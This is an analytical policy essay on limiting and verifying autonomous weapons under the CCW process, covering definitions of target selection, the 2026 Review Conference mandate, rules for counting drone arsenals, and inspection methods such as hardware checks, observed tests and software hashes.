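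The exclusion in subparagraph (a) creates a further problem for anyone counting drones in a depot. A drone might be able either to strike a truck its operator has marked or to search an area for any truck. The same drone would fall outside the characterisation when the operator marked the truck and inside it when the drone searched for one. While it is in the depot, nobody has planned an attack, so nobody has made the choice that would settle its status. Its owner could promise that crews would always choose the targets and argue that none of its drones counted. In den Bosch was chairing a debate about lawful use and had no need to close this gap, but a numerical limit could not work with it. The simplest repair would be to drop the exclusion and ask only whether the drone could select a target by itself.

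### Rival definitions

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets once switched on. It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if its users intend it to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The first definition depends on what the weapon can do and the second on what its users intend, so a drone whose target-selection software is disabled could meet both. Within one department, this causes little difficulty because officials can ask the programme manager what the weapon is for, but two governments that distrust each other would probably each choose the label that suited them.

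The 2012 US directive defined target selection as determining that a target or specific group of targets "is to be engaged". In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) objected that this definition left unclear what an operator had to do, such as whether the operator must move a cursor onto the target or could just say "go" when the computer had found only one candidate. Paragraph 25 is similarly unclear about what counts as "selecting".

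Their own proposal breaks an attack into functions: acquiring, tracking, identifying, grouping, selecting, prioritising and engaging targets. A weapon that performs any of these by itself may count as autonomous, and one that performs all of them is fully autonomous. Because even a simple missile tracks its target, they would exclude a list of weapons that are merely automatic, such as mines, proximity fuses and heat-seeking missiles. Certain fully autonomous defences would also remain legal as exceptions. Like the CFE Treaty, the proposal combines general definitions with lists of types. The lists would make it easier to predict how familiar weapons will be classified, though somebody would have to update them.

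In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, calls the characterisation in paragraph 25 workable and urges states not to narrow it. The ICRC concentrates on the rules that follow, and proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that people or a profile of a person can trigger. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A bus that soldiers used yesterday would not qualify, because it may be carrying civilians today.

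These rules would protect people in a way that a ceiling on numbers would not, but they would be at least as hard to turn into a count. Whether a drone targets tanks or people may depend on which recognition model its owner has loaded, and the same camera and processor can work for both. An inspector would have to establish what the software looks for as well as whether it can choose targets.

### Four weapons as test cases

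The definitions disagree about some weapons already in service. The entries for paragraph 25 assume the weapon is in use, because whether the exclusion for human-chosen targets applies depends on the attack.

| Weapon | Paragraph 25 | US directive | Gubrud and Altmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in defence gun in automatic mode | Probably inside | Autonomous, under supervision | Fully autonomous, but permitted as an exception |
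| Heat-seeking missile fired at a chosen aircraft | Outside | Semi-autonomous | On the list of exclusions |
| Loitering munition sent to find any tank in an area | Inside | Autonomous | Fully autonomous |
| Drone that locks on after its operator picks the target | Outside | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous in some functions |

A close-in defence gun protects a ship or base by firing at incoming missiles, often with only seconds to react. In the United Nations (2026) transcript of 1 September, Singapore used air defence to explain why a human may be unable to intervene meaningfully while such a system is operating. The gun fits the main sentence of paragraph 25 fairly well because it picks targets by characteristics that people have programmed and could kill an aircraft's crew, though its usual targets are uncrewed. Norway said that some delegations wanted to exclude such guns from the text, but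 that including them would do no harm because they raise few concerns about human control.

That reasoning works for rules on use but not for a limit on numbers. If a navy has 200 defensive guns and the treaty allows it 1,000 autonomous weapons, the guns take up a fifth of its allowance. The navy would want an exemption, and other states would want to be sure that nobody could point an exempt gun at something else. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt only defences that protect inhabited places or vehicles, that have accountable human supervisors, and that face threats too fast for a human decision. An inspector could check the first condition from the gun's location, but the other two depend on how its crew uses it.

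Delegations broadly agreed that the characterisation should not cover a missile that homes in on a target its crew has chosen. But China feared that the words about potential targets and their characteristics might cover ordinary missiles, and asked the group to delete them. Deleting them would have left a much bigger loophole, because a government could then have argued that programming a list of vehicle types was enough human intervention.

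Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack, caused the most trouble. The ICRC feared that someone might read "group of targets" to include a whole class, such as tanks in general, which would exclude a tank-hunting munition from the characterisation. Pakistan made a similar point, and said the paradigm case was a munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area and a long period. On the last day, In den Bosch recorded an understanding that largely met their concern. Under it, a specific group is one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system decides which objects in it to strike, the characterisation still covers the system.

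Norway gave examples of where the line might fall. An operator who names an enemy vehicle by its licence plate has chosen a specific target, and one who picks "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" has chosen a specific group. But if the operator names three individual combatants in different parts of the battlefield, Norway thought the system would still fall within the definition. This is odd because the operator has chosen each of the three more precisely than any tank in the convoy.

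The other difficulty, which Brazil pointed out, was that a munition might search for its assigned target for hours or even days while circumstances on the ground changed. A vehicle moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 800 metres in the minute that a missile might take to arrive, but 300 kilometres in six hours. Brazil therefore proposed that the exclusion apply only if personnel also determined the time and circumstances of the engagement. Israel objected that the human had already made the decision that mattered by choosing the target. Singapore added that no commander can determine circumstances that depend on the weather or the enemy, and suggested taking "anticipated circumstances" into account instead. Brazil thought this would defeat the purpose. The understandings that the chair recorded on the last day include no time limit.

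Of the four, a drone that locks on after a human marks its target, such as one with Ukraine's Underdog module, is the easiest to classify during an attack but the hardest in a warehouse. The exclusion clearly covers an attack in which the pilot has marked a vehicle. But if the drone also carries a recognition program, the fact that a pilot marked the target in that attack is poor evidence of how the drone will operate on its next flight.

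### When armed drones looked like cruise missiles

Russia and the United States have already disagreed about whether an old treaty definition covered a new kind of drone. The INF Treaty's ban on ground-launched missiles, which began at a range of 500 kilometres, included cruise missiles that delivered weapons. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. Russia later argued that American armed drones such as the Predator and the Reaper met this definition. They have wings, an engine and weapons but no pilot, and they can fly much further than 500 kilometres.

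The State Department answered in a December 2017 fact sheet that a missile makes a one-way trip, while an armed drone returns to base and flies again. The treaty's definition did not contain the words "one-way", so Russia had a case on the literal wording. But the American reading fitted the treaty as a whole better. The treaty measured a cruise missile's range to its point of impact, after it had flown until its fuel ran out, which is a strange way to measure the range of an aircraft that normally lands.

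The American distinction fits modern drones poorly. Under it, a ground-launched attack drone that destroys itself on a target 1,000 kilometres away would presumably have counted as a cruise missile. An operator could also send a reusable drone on a one-way mission by programming it not to return. The negotiators of 1987 had no reason to consider this, and they left no agreed list of drone types that could have settled whether such a drone counted. Paragraph 25 at least allows for later changes in subparagraph (c), but under the consensus rule a single government can block a change.

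### A legal review instead of a recount

The Geneva texts call for governments to review updates. Under the December 2025 draft, they should review any modification that significantly affects how an existing autonomous weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or what effects it is likely to have. The review is meant to ensure that the weapon still complies with the laws of war. Governments should also prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during an operation, according to the same draft.

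In September 2026 delegations argued about how large a change to a weapon should have to be before it required a review. Mexico shared the concern of Belgium and others about the word "substantial", according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). A high threshold would let a government treat a series of small updates as routine even if together they changed how a weapon chose its targets. Another delegation particularly wanted to keep reviews of substantive modifications to existing systems, according to a United Nations transcript. Türkiye put on record that each state would conduct its reviews under its own legal obligations.

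Such a review produces a national legal opinion, which other governments may never see. The 2025 draft only encouraged governments to exchange their review practices voluntarily, with allowances for national security and commercial secrets. Suppose a country updates 1,000 remotely operated drones so that they can select their own targets, and its lawyers correctly conclude that it can use them lawfully. The country has complied with the draft, although it now has 1,000 more autonomous weapons. Under a numerical limit, the same update would have to trigger a notification and a new count, much as New START required notice when a missile changed status.

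Pakistan told the group that the characterisation did not by itself prohibit, permit or oblige anything, and that not every word had to be watertight. Switzerland called it a working text and not the final scope of an instrument. Loose wording is probably acceptable for rules on use, because the owner of a borderline weapon must use it lawfully whether or not the text covers it. Under a numerical limit, the owner of a covered weapon may have to scrap it or give up another one, so governments would fight much harder over each word. Ambiguities that they could tolerate in September 2026 would become disputes about compliance.

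### The mandate of November 2026

The experts' report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026. According to the United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, In den Bosch said the group had recommended that the conference endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Human Rights Watch thought the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

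In September 2025, Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate from the draft text. A year later more than 70 states were in favour, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). At the preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute, and warned that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would solve nothing. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to keep its weapons under human control. China and the United Kingdom called for a mandate that could win wide agreement, and neither insisted on a binding treaty.

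The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The CCW decides by consensus, and Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented the 128 states parties from authorising treaty negotiations. Instead, they gave the Group of Governmental Experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They will decide after the drafting is complete whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

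The United States had favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

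The main dispute was over the legal force of rules on use, not a ceiling on numbers. When the experts meet again in 2027, they will have to draft substantive provisions and, by the end of the mandate, recommend a legal form. They could also settle whether disabled software counts as a capability, which matters for both rules on use and any later limit on numbers.

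## Choosing what to count, worked through one arsenal

How much a limit on autonomous weapons constrains a state depends on what the treaty counts. To compare the choices, suppose a state has 1,000 armed drones of three types.

| Type | Number | Autonomous attack software |
|---|---|---|
| X | 200 | Enabled |
| X | 300 | Disabled |
| Y | 400 | Installable |
| Z | 100 | None, and no hardware that could run it |

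Drones of the same type look alike from the outside, and the state can send new software to its whole fleet in a few hours.

### Five counts and one overnight update

A treaty could count only the drones whose autonomous attack software is enabled, or every drone with the software installed. It could use a type rule, so that all type X drones count once one of them has attacked a target autonomously in a test. It could also count every drone whose hardware could run the software, or every armed drone.

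Now suppose the state installs and enables the software overnight on every drone that can run it, bringing its total of autonomous drones to 900.

| What the treaty counts | Count before the update | Autonomous drones missed after it | Remotely operated drones counted before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabled software | 200 | 700 | 0 |
| Installed software | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| Type X, after a test | 500 | 400 | 300 |
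| Suitable hardware | 900 | 0 | 700 |
| Every armed drone | 1,000 | 0 | 800 |

The last two columns show two kinds of error. A rule can miss drones that become autonomous after the count, or it can count drones that attack only on an operator's command. The two errors add up to 700 under every rule except the one that counts all armed drones, because 700 drones are remotely operated now but could become autonomous with an update. A rule must either count each of these drones or leave it out, so negotiators can choose which error they prefer but can't avoid error altogether. Counting all armed drones also includes the 100 type Z drones, which no update could make autonomous.

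An honest state would report the update, and its count would then include the missed drones. Missing them matters if the state doesn't report it, or if it waits until the night before an attack.

The count of zero for suitable hardware could become outdated. Technicians could fit the 100 type Z drones with cheap modules in a few days, which would leave 100 autonomous drones outside the count. Programmers might also write recognition software that runs on a weaker processor, which would make type Z hardware "suitable" without any change to the drones. A count of every armed drone would have included them from the start.

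### What a ceiling of 300 would cost

Suppose the treaty limits each state to 300 items, whatever kind of item it counts, and a state complies while giving up as little as possible. The state then sends out the same overnight update.

| What the treaty counts | Least the state must do | Armed drones left | Autonomous drones possible after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabled software | Nothing | 1,000 | 900 |
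| Installed software | Delete the software from 200 type X drones | 1,000 | 900 |
| Type X, after a test | Give up 200 type X drones | 800 | 700 |
| Suitable hardware | Give up 600 type X or Y drones | 400 | 300 |
| Every armed drone | Give up 700 drones | 300 | Up to 300 |

With a limit on enabled software, the state could switch on another 100 drones and still comply. A limit on installed software would force it to delete some files, which it could restore in minutes. The count under the type rule is also 500, but that limit would be harder to meet because deleting a program does not change a drone's type. Counting suitable hardware would limit the state to 300 autonomous drones even after the update, but the state would have to scrap 600 drones or remove their processors. It could choose 600 that had never attacked without an operator.

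A treaty can correct for a broad count by setting a higher ceiling. If negotiators limited drones with suitable hardware to 900, the state would give up nothing, but its rivals would at least know that it could not have more than 900 autonomous drones the next day. A ceiling on enabled software could not give them that assurance, because even under a limit of zero, the state could disable the software on its 200 autonomous drones, pass every inspection and enable it on all 900 by the next morning.

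Combining two limits would spread the burden. New START had separate limits on deployed and total launchers. The CFE Treaty nested its limits. According to NTI, an American research group on nuclear and other threats, the treaty allowed each group of states 30,000 armoured combat vehicles. No more than 18,000 of these could be infantry fighting vehicles or heavy armament combat vehicles, and no more than 1,500 could be heavy armament combat vehicles. A drone treaty might allow 300 drones with the software installed and 600 with suitable hardware. The state could comply by giving up 200 type X drones and 100 type Y drones. It would keep 700 armed drones, of which 600 could be autonomous after an update.

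Governments would also judge each rule by its effect on their rivals. Suppose a neighbouring state has 300 drones with enabled software and 700 without suitable hardware. If the treaty counted enabled software, the neighbour would have 300 autonomous weapons to the first state's 200. If it counted suitable hardware, the neighbour would still have 300, but the first state would have 900 and would have to give up 600 while the neighbour gave up none. The two governments would probably argue for different rules even if both could verify every rule perfectly.

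### Precedents, proposals and objections

Counting enabled software resembles New START's count of the re-entry vehicles actually on each missile. It would limit the weapons that worry people and leave remotely operated drones alone. Altmann makes nearly the same distinction, but would ban autonomous weapons, except close-in defences, rather than cap their number. Remotely operated weapons would remain legal. But switching software back on is far quicker than putting a warhead back on a missile, so Altmann would check attacks after they happen.

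The CFE Treaty counted multi-purpose helicopters if they had the fittings for guided weapons, which is a precedent for counting drones by their installed software. Inspectors could see those fittings, but to check software they would need access to the drone's computer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) call such inspections a "weak solution" unless states can deal with updates made after the inspectors leave. They suggest that continuously monitoring the software, or building the relevant functions into hardware, might eventually solve this.

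A chance discovery would matter more under a type rule, like the one SALT II used for missiles with several warheads. Suppose inspectors, or soldiers examining wreckage, find autonomous attack software on one type Y drone. If the treaty counts installed software, the discovery adds one drone to the state's total. Under a type rule, it adds all 400 type Y drones unless the state shows that the others are different. A government considering a secret update would have to weigh that risk.

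The difficulty is deciding what counts as a type. SALT II dealt with a handful of missile types that each took years to develop. Drone makers change their designs constantly, and the same guidance module fits many airframes. An owner could also claim that the drone in the wreckage was a one-off experiment. A committee that had to decide on every new type by consensus, as under the CFE Treaty, could hardly keep up.

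START I assigned some new missiles a minimum number of warheads based on how much weight they could lift, which is similar to counting drones by their hardware. Scharre and Lamberth consider restricting the supply of specialised AI chips, but only if the weapons need those chips and a few countries control their production. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, similarly suggests export controls on hardware designed to run machine learning in military systems. Russia already puts cheap Nvidia minicomputers in its attack drones, so such restrictions seem to have come too late for small drones. A count of suitable hardware would also include many drones that use a processor and camera only to navigate.

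Counting every armed drone has the most precedents. The CFE Treaty counted every version of a listed combat aircraft, even those without bombs. Scharre and Lamberth point out that Cold War governments worried mainly about the nuclear warheads some missiles carried, but several treaties limited whole classes of missiles because a limit on nuclear-armed ones alone would have been harder to check. They suggest that states that fear swarms of small drones that hunt people could likewise ban all small armed drones, instead of trying to separate the "smart" ones from the "dumb" ones.

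A broader ban would cover armed uncrewed vehicles of every size. Altmann thinks this would be best for security and verification, because inspectors could check vehicles for bomb bays, machine guns and attachment points under the wings. They could do this by visiting bases and observing military exercises, much as they did under the CFE Treaty. But Altmann thinks it is too late for such a ban, since too many countries own armed drones and will not give them up soon.

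The war in Ukraine has strengthened that objection. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), by the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, attributes 60% of Russian losses to FPV drones. Even if that figure is too high, armies now depend on these weapons. Scharre and Lamberth, who wrote before FPV drones were so widely used, regard military value as the most important factor in whether states will accept a limit. By that test, a ban on small armed drones has become much less likely.

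Altmann's argument for a narrower ban has also weakened somewhat. In April 2024, Altmann argued that states could still agree to give up autonomous weapons that search an area for targets, because none existed yet, except possibly early models. The evidence from 2026 suggests that Russia has since fielded such weapons.

Small drones also lack many of the visible features that Altmann would have inspectors look for. A soldier can turn an ordinary quadcopter into an armed drone by attaching a grenade, and can reverse the change by removing it. The Moscow Times reports an estimate by Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's top commander, that Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026 and, separately, 7.8 million drone warheads and payloads. If the treaty counted only drones with a warhead attached, Russia could store the two apart and declare almost none. Counting every drone that could carry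 a warhead would bring a large part of the civilian market under the treaty.

### Millions of small drones

Syrskyi's estimate comes to 20,000 FPV drones a day. Denis Manturov, Russia's first deputy prime minister, gave a similar figure in a June 2026 interview. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, he said Russian companies could supply more than 15,000 a day, as many as they had made in a month in 2023. That rate would be about 5.5 million a year.

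Ukrainian officials have given very different figures for their country's drone production. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine made 10 million drones a year and aimed to make 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). A month earlier, a senior defence ministry official had given a figure of four million a year, according to Korshak's *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help* (2026). In January, the National Security and Defense Council had put the country's capacity for FPV drones alone at more than eight million. The speakers may have been counting different things, such as what factories can make and what the army receives, but a treaty's first data exchange would have to replace such figures with one agreed number.

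The United States buys far fewer drones. In June 2026 it was taking delivery of 30,000 and planned to order 60,000 more in September under its $1.1 billion Drone Dominance programme, according to dpa-AFX's *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More* (2026). Harper (2026) confirms in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 from the winners of its second competition. If Russia meets its reported plan, it will make as many FPV drones in five days as the United States intends to buy in both orders.

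There is much less public information about China's current output. *Regulating and Limiting the Proliferation of Armed Drones*, published in 2020 by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, named China, the United States and Israel as the three countries that dominated the armed drone market. Any useful limit would have to include China, and the other parties would depend heavily on what it chose to declare.

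NATO credits the CFE Treaty with the destruction of more than 100,000 weapons, a higher total than other estimates. At the rate Syrskyi estimates, Russia would make that many FPV drones in five days. Small drones are also harder to count than tanks. Inspectors could count tanks in a yard, but they couldn't open every box in a warehouse that held thousands of drones.

A small percentage error also becomes a large force when the total is in the millions.

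| Weapon | Number | One percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| Russian FPV drones planned for 2026 | 7.3 million | 73,000 |
| Ukrainian long-range drones, a year's output at the August 2026 rate | 110,000 | 1,100 |
| Russian Geran attack drones in reserve, October 2026 | 6,200 | 62 |
| American uncrewed combat aircraft planned by 2032 | 500 | 5 |

If inspectors counted FPV drones with 99% accuracy, which would be an extraordinary achievement, they could still miss 73,000 of them.

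States have banned cheap, mass-produced weapons before. Scharre and Lamberth note that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions have no formal inspection system but require states to report on the destruction of their stocks. A ban is easier to check than a ceiling because one landmine in the wrong place is evidence of a violation. Under a ceiling of a million FPV drones, finding one in a warehouse would not show that its owner had exceeded the limit.

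### When the stock turns over in days

A ceiling on holdings works well for tanks, which last for decades, but many attack drones fly only once. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) quotes Zelensky as saying Ukraine averaged 300 long-range drones a day and wanted to reach 1,000. A state that made 300 a day and launched them all could use nearly 110,000 in a year without ever holding more than 300, so it would comply with the ceiling in the worked example throughout a war.

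This is a reason to limit production instead. Péczeli likewise concludes from the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, which limited the leading naval powers' battleships, that the capacity to build more weapons matters as well as the number in service. Larger drones need moulds, engines and assembly lines, and Russia makes most of its long-range attack drones in one industrial zone, Alabuga in Tatarstan, according to NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026). According to leaked documents described in Vivdych's *Russia's secret drone math* (2026), a single carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan could supply bodies for 28,000 more drones a year and raise Russia's output of Shahed-type drones by 78% by 2029.

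Outsiders still find it hard to estimate production of these drones, even though they are more than three metres long and Ukraine has strong reasons to count them carefully. If both of Vivdych's figures describe the same increase, Russia was making about 36,000 a year before it. Ukrainian military intelligence told NV in October 2026 that Russia was making about 4,000 jet-powered drones a month and about 2,000 of the older propeller-driven Geran-2, or 72,000 a year in total. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled*, citing RBC-Ukraine, puts the output of jet-powered drones at only 2,000 a month. Military intelligence puts the reserve at 6,200 Gerans of all versions, while RBC-Ukraine puts it at about 10,000 drones with piston engines alone.

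Inspectors inside a factory could do much better, but they would need to know what to count. Russia's output of about 10,000 larger drones a month includes reconnaissance drones and unarmed decoys. A limit on all airframes would include the decoys, while a limit on armed drones would give the owner a reason to ship drones as decoys and add warheads elsewhere. Small FPV drones would be even harder to count because workshops can assemble them from commercial parts. A production limit would cap the number of drones that could be autonomous, as a count of every armed drone would, but it would not show how many were.

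SALT II limited launchers partly because they were easier to see than missiles, and each silo held one missile. Counting launchers works badly for drones. A launch ramp for long-range drones can be reused, so a state with 20 ramps could launch 200 drones a night if each ramp launched ten. FPV drones take off from the ground, so they have no launcher to count. Counting launchers might work for drones fired from ship tubes or large sealed containers, if crews could not reload them quickly.

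Control stations are an even less suitable unit because they are needed for remote operation. A limit of 100 stations would restrict a state that kept its drones under human control but have little effect on one that had made its drones autonomous, so it would give armies another reason to remove the operator.

The number of stations is more useful as a warning sign. Altmann suggests that investigators look for swarm attacks that would have needed an unrealistic number of operators. If a state has 100 stations that each control one drone at a time, and 400 of its drones manoeuvre towards different targets at the same moment, at least 300 are flying without an operator in control. A person may still have chosen their targets, because a module such as Underdog lets a pilot mark a target, leave the drone to finish the attack and move on to another drone.

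### Drawing the line by size or range

A treaty could count only drones above a certain size or range. Scharre and Lamberth recommend considering features that are easy to observe and hard to change, including weight, endurance and payload. States could then put any sensors and software they liked inside. Suppose type X is a long-range drone with a wingspan of three metres, and types Y and Z are quadcopters that fit in a rucksack. A limit on drones with a wingspan above two metres would count 500 drones, all of type X. It would leave out 400 small drones that an update could make autonomous, but these would have the shortest range.

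Any threshold encourages designers to stay just below it. Péczeli notes that after the Washington conference, competition shifted from battleships and aircraft carriers to smaller warships. Drone makers could respond faster than shipyards did. If the limit began at a range of 500 kilometres, a manufacturer could sell a drone that flew 490 kilometres on a half-full tank. Negotiators would therefore have to define range by the most fuel the drone could carry, and would probably want a limit on size as well.

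Governments can also move a threshold after agreeing to it. The 35 countries in the Missile Technology Control Regime restrict exports of missiles and drones according to how far they can carry a given payload. Bugos (2023), in *Arms Control Tomorrow*, says experts often suggest extending the regime, among other existing arrangements, to drones and autonomous weapons, though it controls exports and does not limit how many weapons a country has. In 2020 the US government reinterpreted the regime's guidelines so that more American combat drones fell into the less restrictive category, according to the course text *uncrewed military systems*. Daily Sabah's *Trump reportedly plans to revise 1987 treaty to allow US drone exports* describes a later plan to treat large drones as aircraft like the F-16, which would allow the sale of more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia.

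The regime is voluntary, so Washington could change its interpretation of the rules without anyone else's consent. The parties to a numerical limit would need to write the measurements into the treaty and change them only by unanimous agreement, but one government could then block an update that all the others considered overdue.

### Large aircraft and ships

Large uncrewed aircraft should be much easier to count. DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026) reports that the US Air Force aims to have 500 of its first Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2032. That is about 7% of the 6,800 combat aircraft that the CFE Treaty allowed each group of states. The uncrewed aircraft come from known factories, need maintenance crews and can carry permanent serial numbers. Inspectors could count them at airfields much as they counted crewed fighters.

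Péczeli is sceptical about counting rules for most emerging technologies, many of which "cannot be counted", but makes an exception for hypersonic glide vehicles, which a treaty could cap by number. A large uncrewed aircraft is more like a glide vehicle than a computer program, because a factory has to build each one. A treaty that counted these aircraft would have to ignore their software, though, because the Air Force wants to be able to replace it quickly.

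A workable clause might allow each state 500 uncrewed aircraft that weigh more than 1,000 kilograms unladen and can carry weapons, and count every aircraft of a type once one of them has carried a weapon. Inspectors could check compliance with scales, photographs and a list of serial numbers. The clause would cap large autonomous aircraft at 500 without mentioning autonomy, but it would also count remotely piloted aircraft. If Saudi Arabia bought 100 Reapers, they would use up a fifth of its allowance even if a pilot controlled every attack.

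Governments might accept that drawback if the ceiling were close to what they already planned. According to Péczeli, arms control very often records decisions that states have already made about their forces, as the Washington conference did when budgets were limiting shipbuilding anyway. The American plan alone would fill a ceiling of 500, so the United States would have to retire its Reapers or buy fewer new aircraft. A ceiling high enough for both the Reapers and the new aircraft would limit only later additions. A treaty on large aircraft would also be easier to negotiate among the few countries that build them than among the 40 or so that have armed drones. Scharre and Lamberth find that complicated rules have worked mainly in bilateral treaties limiting weapons in peacetime.

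Ships vary more. The Washington Naval Treaty had no provision for verification. Scharre and Lamberth suggest this may be because governments expected to see each other's large warships under construction. They could expect to see an uncrewed warship of similar size being built too, but many uncrewed vessels are no bigger than a speedboat, and some operate under water. In 2026 the Pentagon delivered more than 100 uncrewed surface and underwater vessels to its command for the Middle East, along with more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). A hundred vessels are few enough to count, but a boat that fits in a shed is easy to hide. A limit would probably have to cover only vessels that displace at least several hundred tonnes.

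Rules of conduct could cover some of what such a limit left out. CNAS (2024), the Washington think tank that also published Scharre and Lamberth's study, recommends extending existing American and Chinese agreements on encounters at sea and in the air to uncrewed craft. It also proposes defining possible exclusion zones for armed uncrewed craft, keeping nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft, and agreeing on a signal that an operator has lost control. Other states could often see whether a vessel had entered a forbidden zone, whatever software it was running. But the rules would not limit how many autonomous vessels a navy kept in port.

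## Checking weapons before they are used

A treaty that counted every armed drone would require inspectors to find and count them. Any narrower rule would also require inspectors to establish what a drone contains before anyone flies it into battle. In roughly increasing order of intrusiveness, they could examine its hardware, watch it in tests, compare its software with a declared version, query a protected chip to learn which software is running, or read the code.

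| Check | What a good result shows | What the host gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the hardware | The drone lacks a part that autonomous attack needs | Sensors, processor and layout |
| Watch tests and exercises | The drone waited for its operator that day | Performance and tactics |
| Compare hashes | The files match the declared version | Which drones run the same version |
| Ask a protected chip | The declared version is running now | The version, and perhaps the size of the fleet |
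| Read the code | How the drone decides whether to attack | Nearly everything, including weaknesses |

### Examining the hardware

An inspector who opens a drone can look for a camera or radar, a processor that can analyse images in flight, a data link, and a warhead or weapon mounts. A missing part is good evidence that the drone cannot attack autonomously, because no software update can supply it. If all the parts are there, the inspector learns only that the drone could run autonomous attack software. That would be enough for a treaty that counted suitable hardware, but it would not show whether the software was enabled, disabled or missing.

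In *AI Verification*, one of the first detailed proposals for such inspections, Mittelsteadt (2021) suggested looking for specialised AI chips as a "first pass" to pick out weapons for closer study. The idea drew on a forecast that one type of specialised chip would make up 70% of the chips in AI systems within five years. Mittelsteadt warned that ordinary processors might be enough for small drones, so the absence of an AI chip would not rule out autonomy. Finding one is not conclusive either, because some drones use such a chip only to navigate.

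*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a state could also show that a drone's computing power, memory, internal bandwidth or electrical supply is too low for full autonomy. Or the state could reveal enough of the design to prove that the onboard AI cannot fire the weapon. An automated system elsewhere could still send the command to fire, but the drone would then depend on a link that an enemy could jam.

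Harack and colleagues think both methods are technically possible but doubt that governments would tolerate them, because an adversary could use nearly any detail of a weapon's design against it. The model of a thermal camera, for example, might show an enemy what kind of camouflage would work. A neutral inspector could reduce this risk by reporting only whether the drone passed.

The dispute over the American launchers in Romania and Poland shows how much easier it is to check for an object than for a capability. Russia had asked to confirm that the launchers could not fire offensive missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S., NATO Security Proposals*, the United States offered in January 2022 only to discuss ways of confirming that there were no Tomahawk missiles at the two sites, if Russia offered similar transparency at two missile bases of America's choosing.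 Inspectors could have confirmed that by looking into the launch tubes, but they would still not have known whether the launchers could fire a Tomahawk brought in later.

### Watching tests and exercises

Altmann wants states to accept foreign observers at military manoeuvres as well as inspections of their bases. Observers can prove that a drone is autonomous but not that it is remotely operated. If a drone finds a dummy tank and dives at it while its operator's console is switched off, the observers have seen an autonomous attack. Under a type rule, every drone of that type would then count. If the drone waits for a command, the observers cannot rule out an autonomous mode that the host chose not to show them.

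Observers could make the test harder by picking a drone at random and asking the host to cut its link in mid-flight. A drone that then flew home would pass. But a host that expected the request could load software that made every drone fly home, and replace that software the next day.

Observers would also miss most of a drone's development, because it does not require tests as visible as the missile flights that SALT II relied on. Rivals can learn from exercises how fast a drone flies and how it reacts to jamming, so a host would have good military reasons to limit what observers saw.

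### Comparing hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. It changes if any bit of the file changes, and it does not reveal the file. Mittelsteadt gives the example of the Book of Genesis, nearly 40,000 words, which a common hash function reduces to a string of 64 characters. Moving a single comma would produce a completely different string. Inspectors could compute and keep a hash of a drone's software on their first visit, then compare it with the hash they got on the next, without ever needing a copy of the software.

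A matching hash shows that two files are identical. Someone could in theory write a different program with the same hash, but Mittelsteadt estimates that with the best hash functions this might take decades. But the hash's 64 characters contain no usable information about what the program does. Suppose a state declares that its drones run version 12, and version 12 includes a disabled mode for selecting targets. Every drone would match the declaration, and inspectors would not learn from the hashes that the mode existed.

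Somebody therefore has to examine the declared version. Harack and colleagues divide the task in the same way. The owner first shows that a model follows the rules, then that the weapon contains that model. Hashes help with the second step. If inspectors or a neutral body had examined version 12 and found no autonomous attack software in it, a matching hash would extend that finding to every drone with the same files, so a thousand drones would need one code review instead of a thousand.

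A mismatch is harder to interpret, because fixing a battery warning changes the hash just as much as adding a targeting mode. Armies that update their drones every few weeks would keep producing mismatches, and each new version would need another declaration and perhaps another review. Negotiators would also have to decide which files must match. If a settings file determines whether autonomous attack is enabled, inspectors need to check that file too. But flight logs and serial numbers differ on every drone, so a single hash of everything on board would never match.

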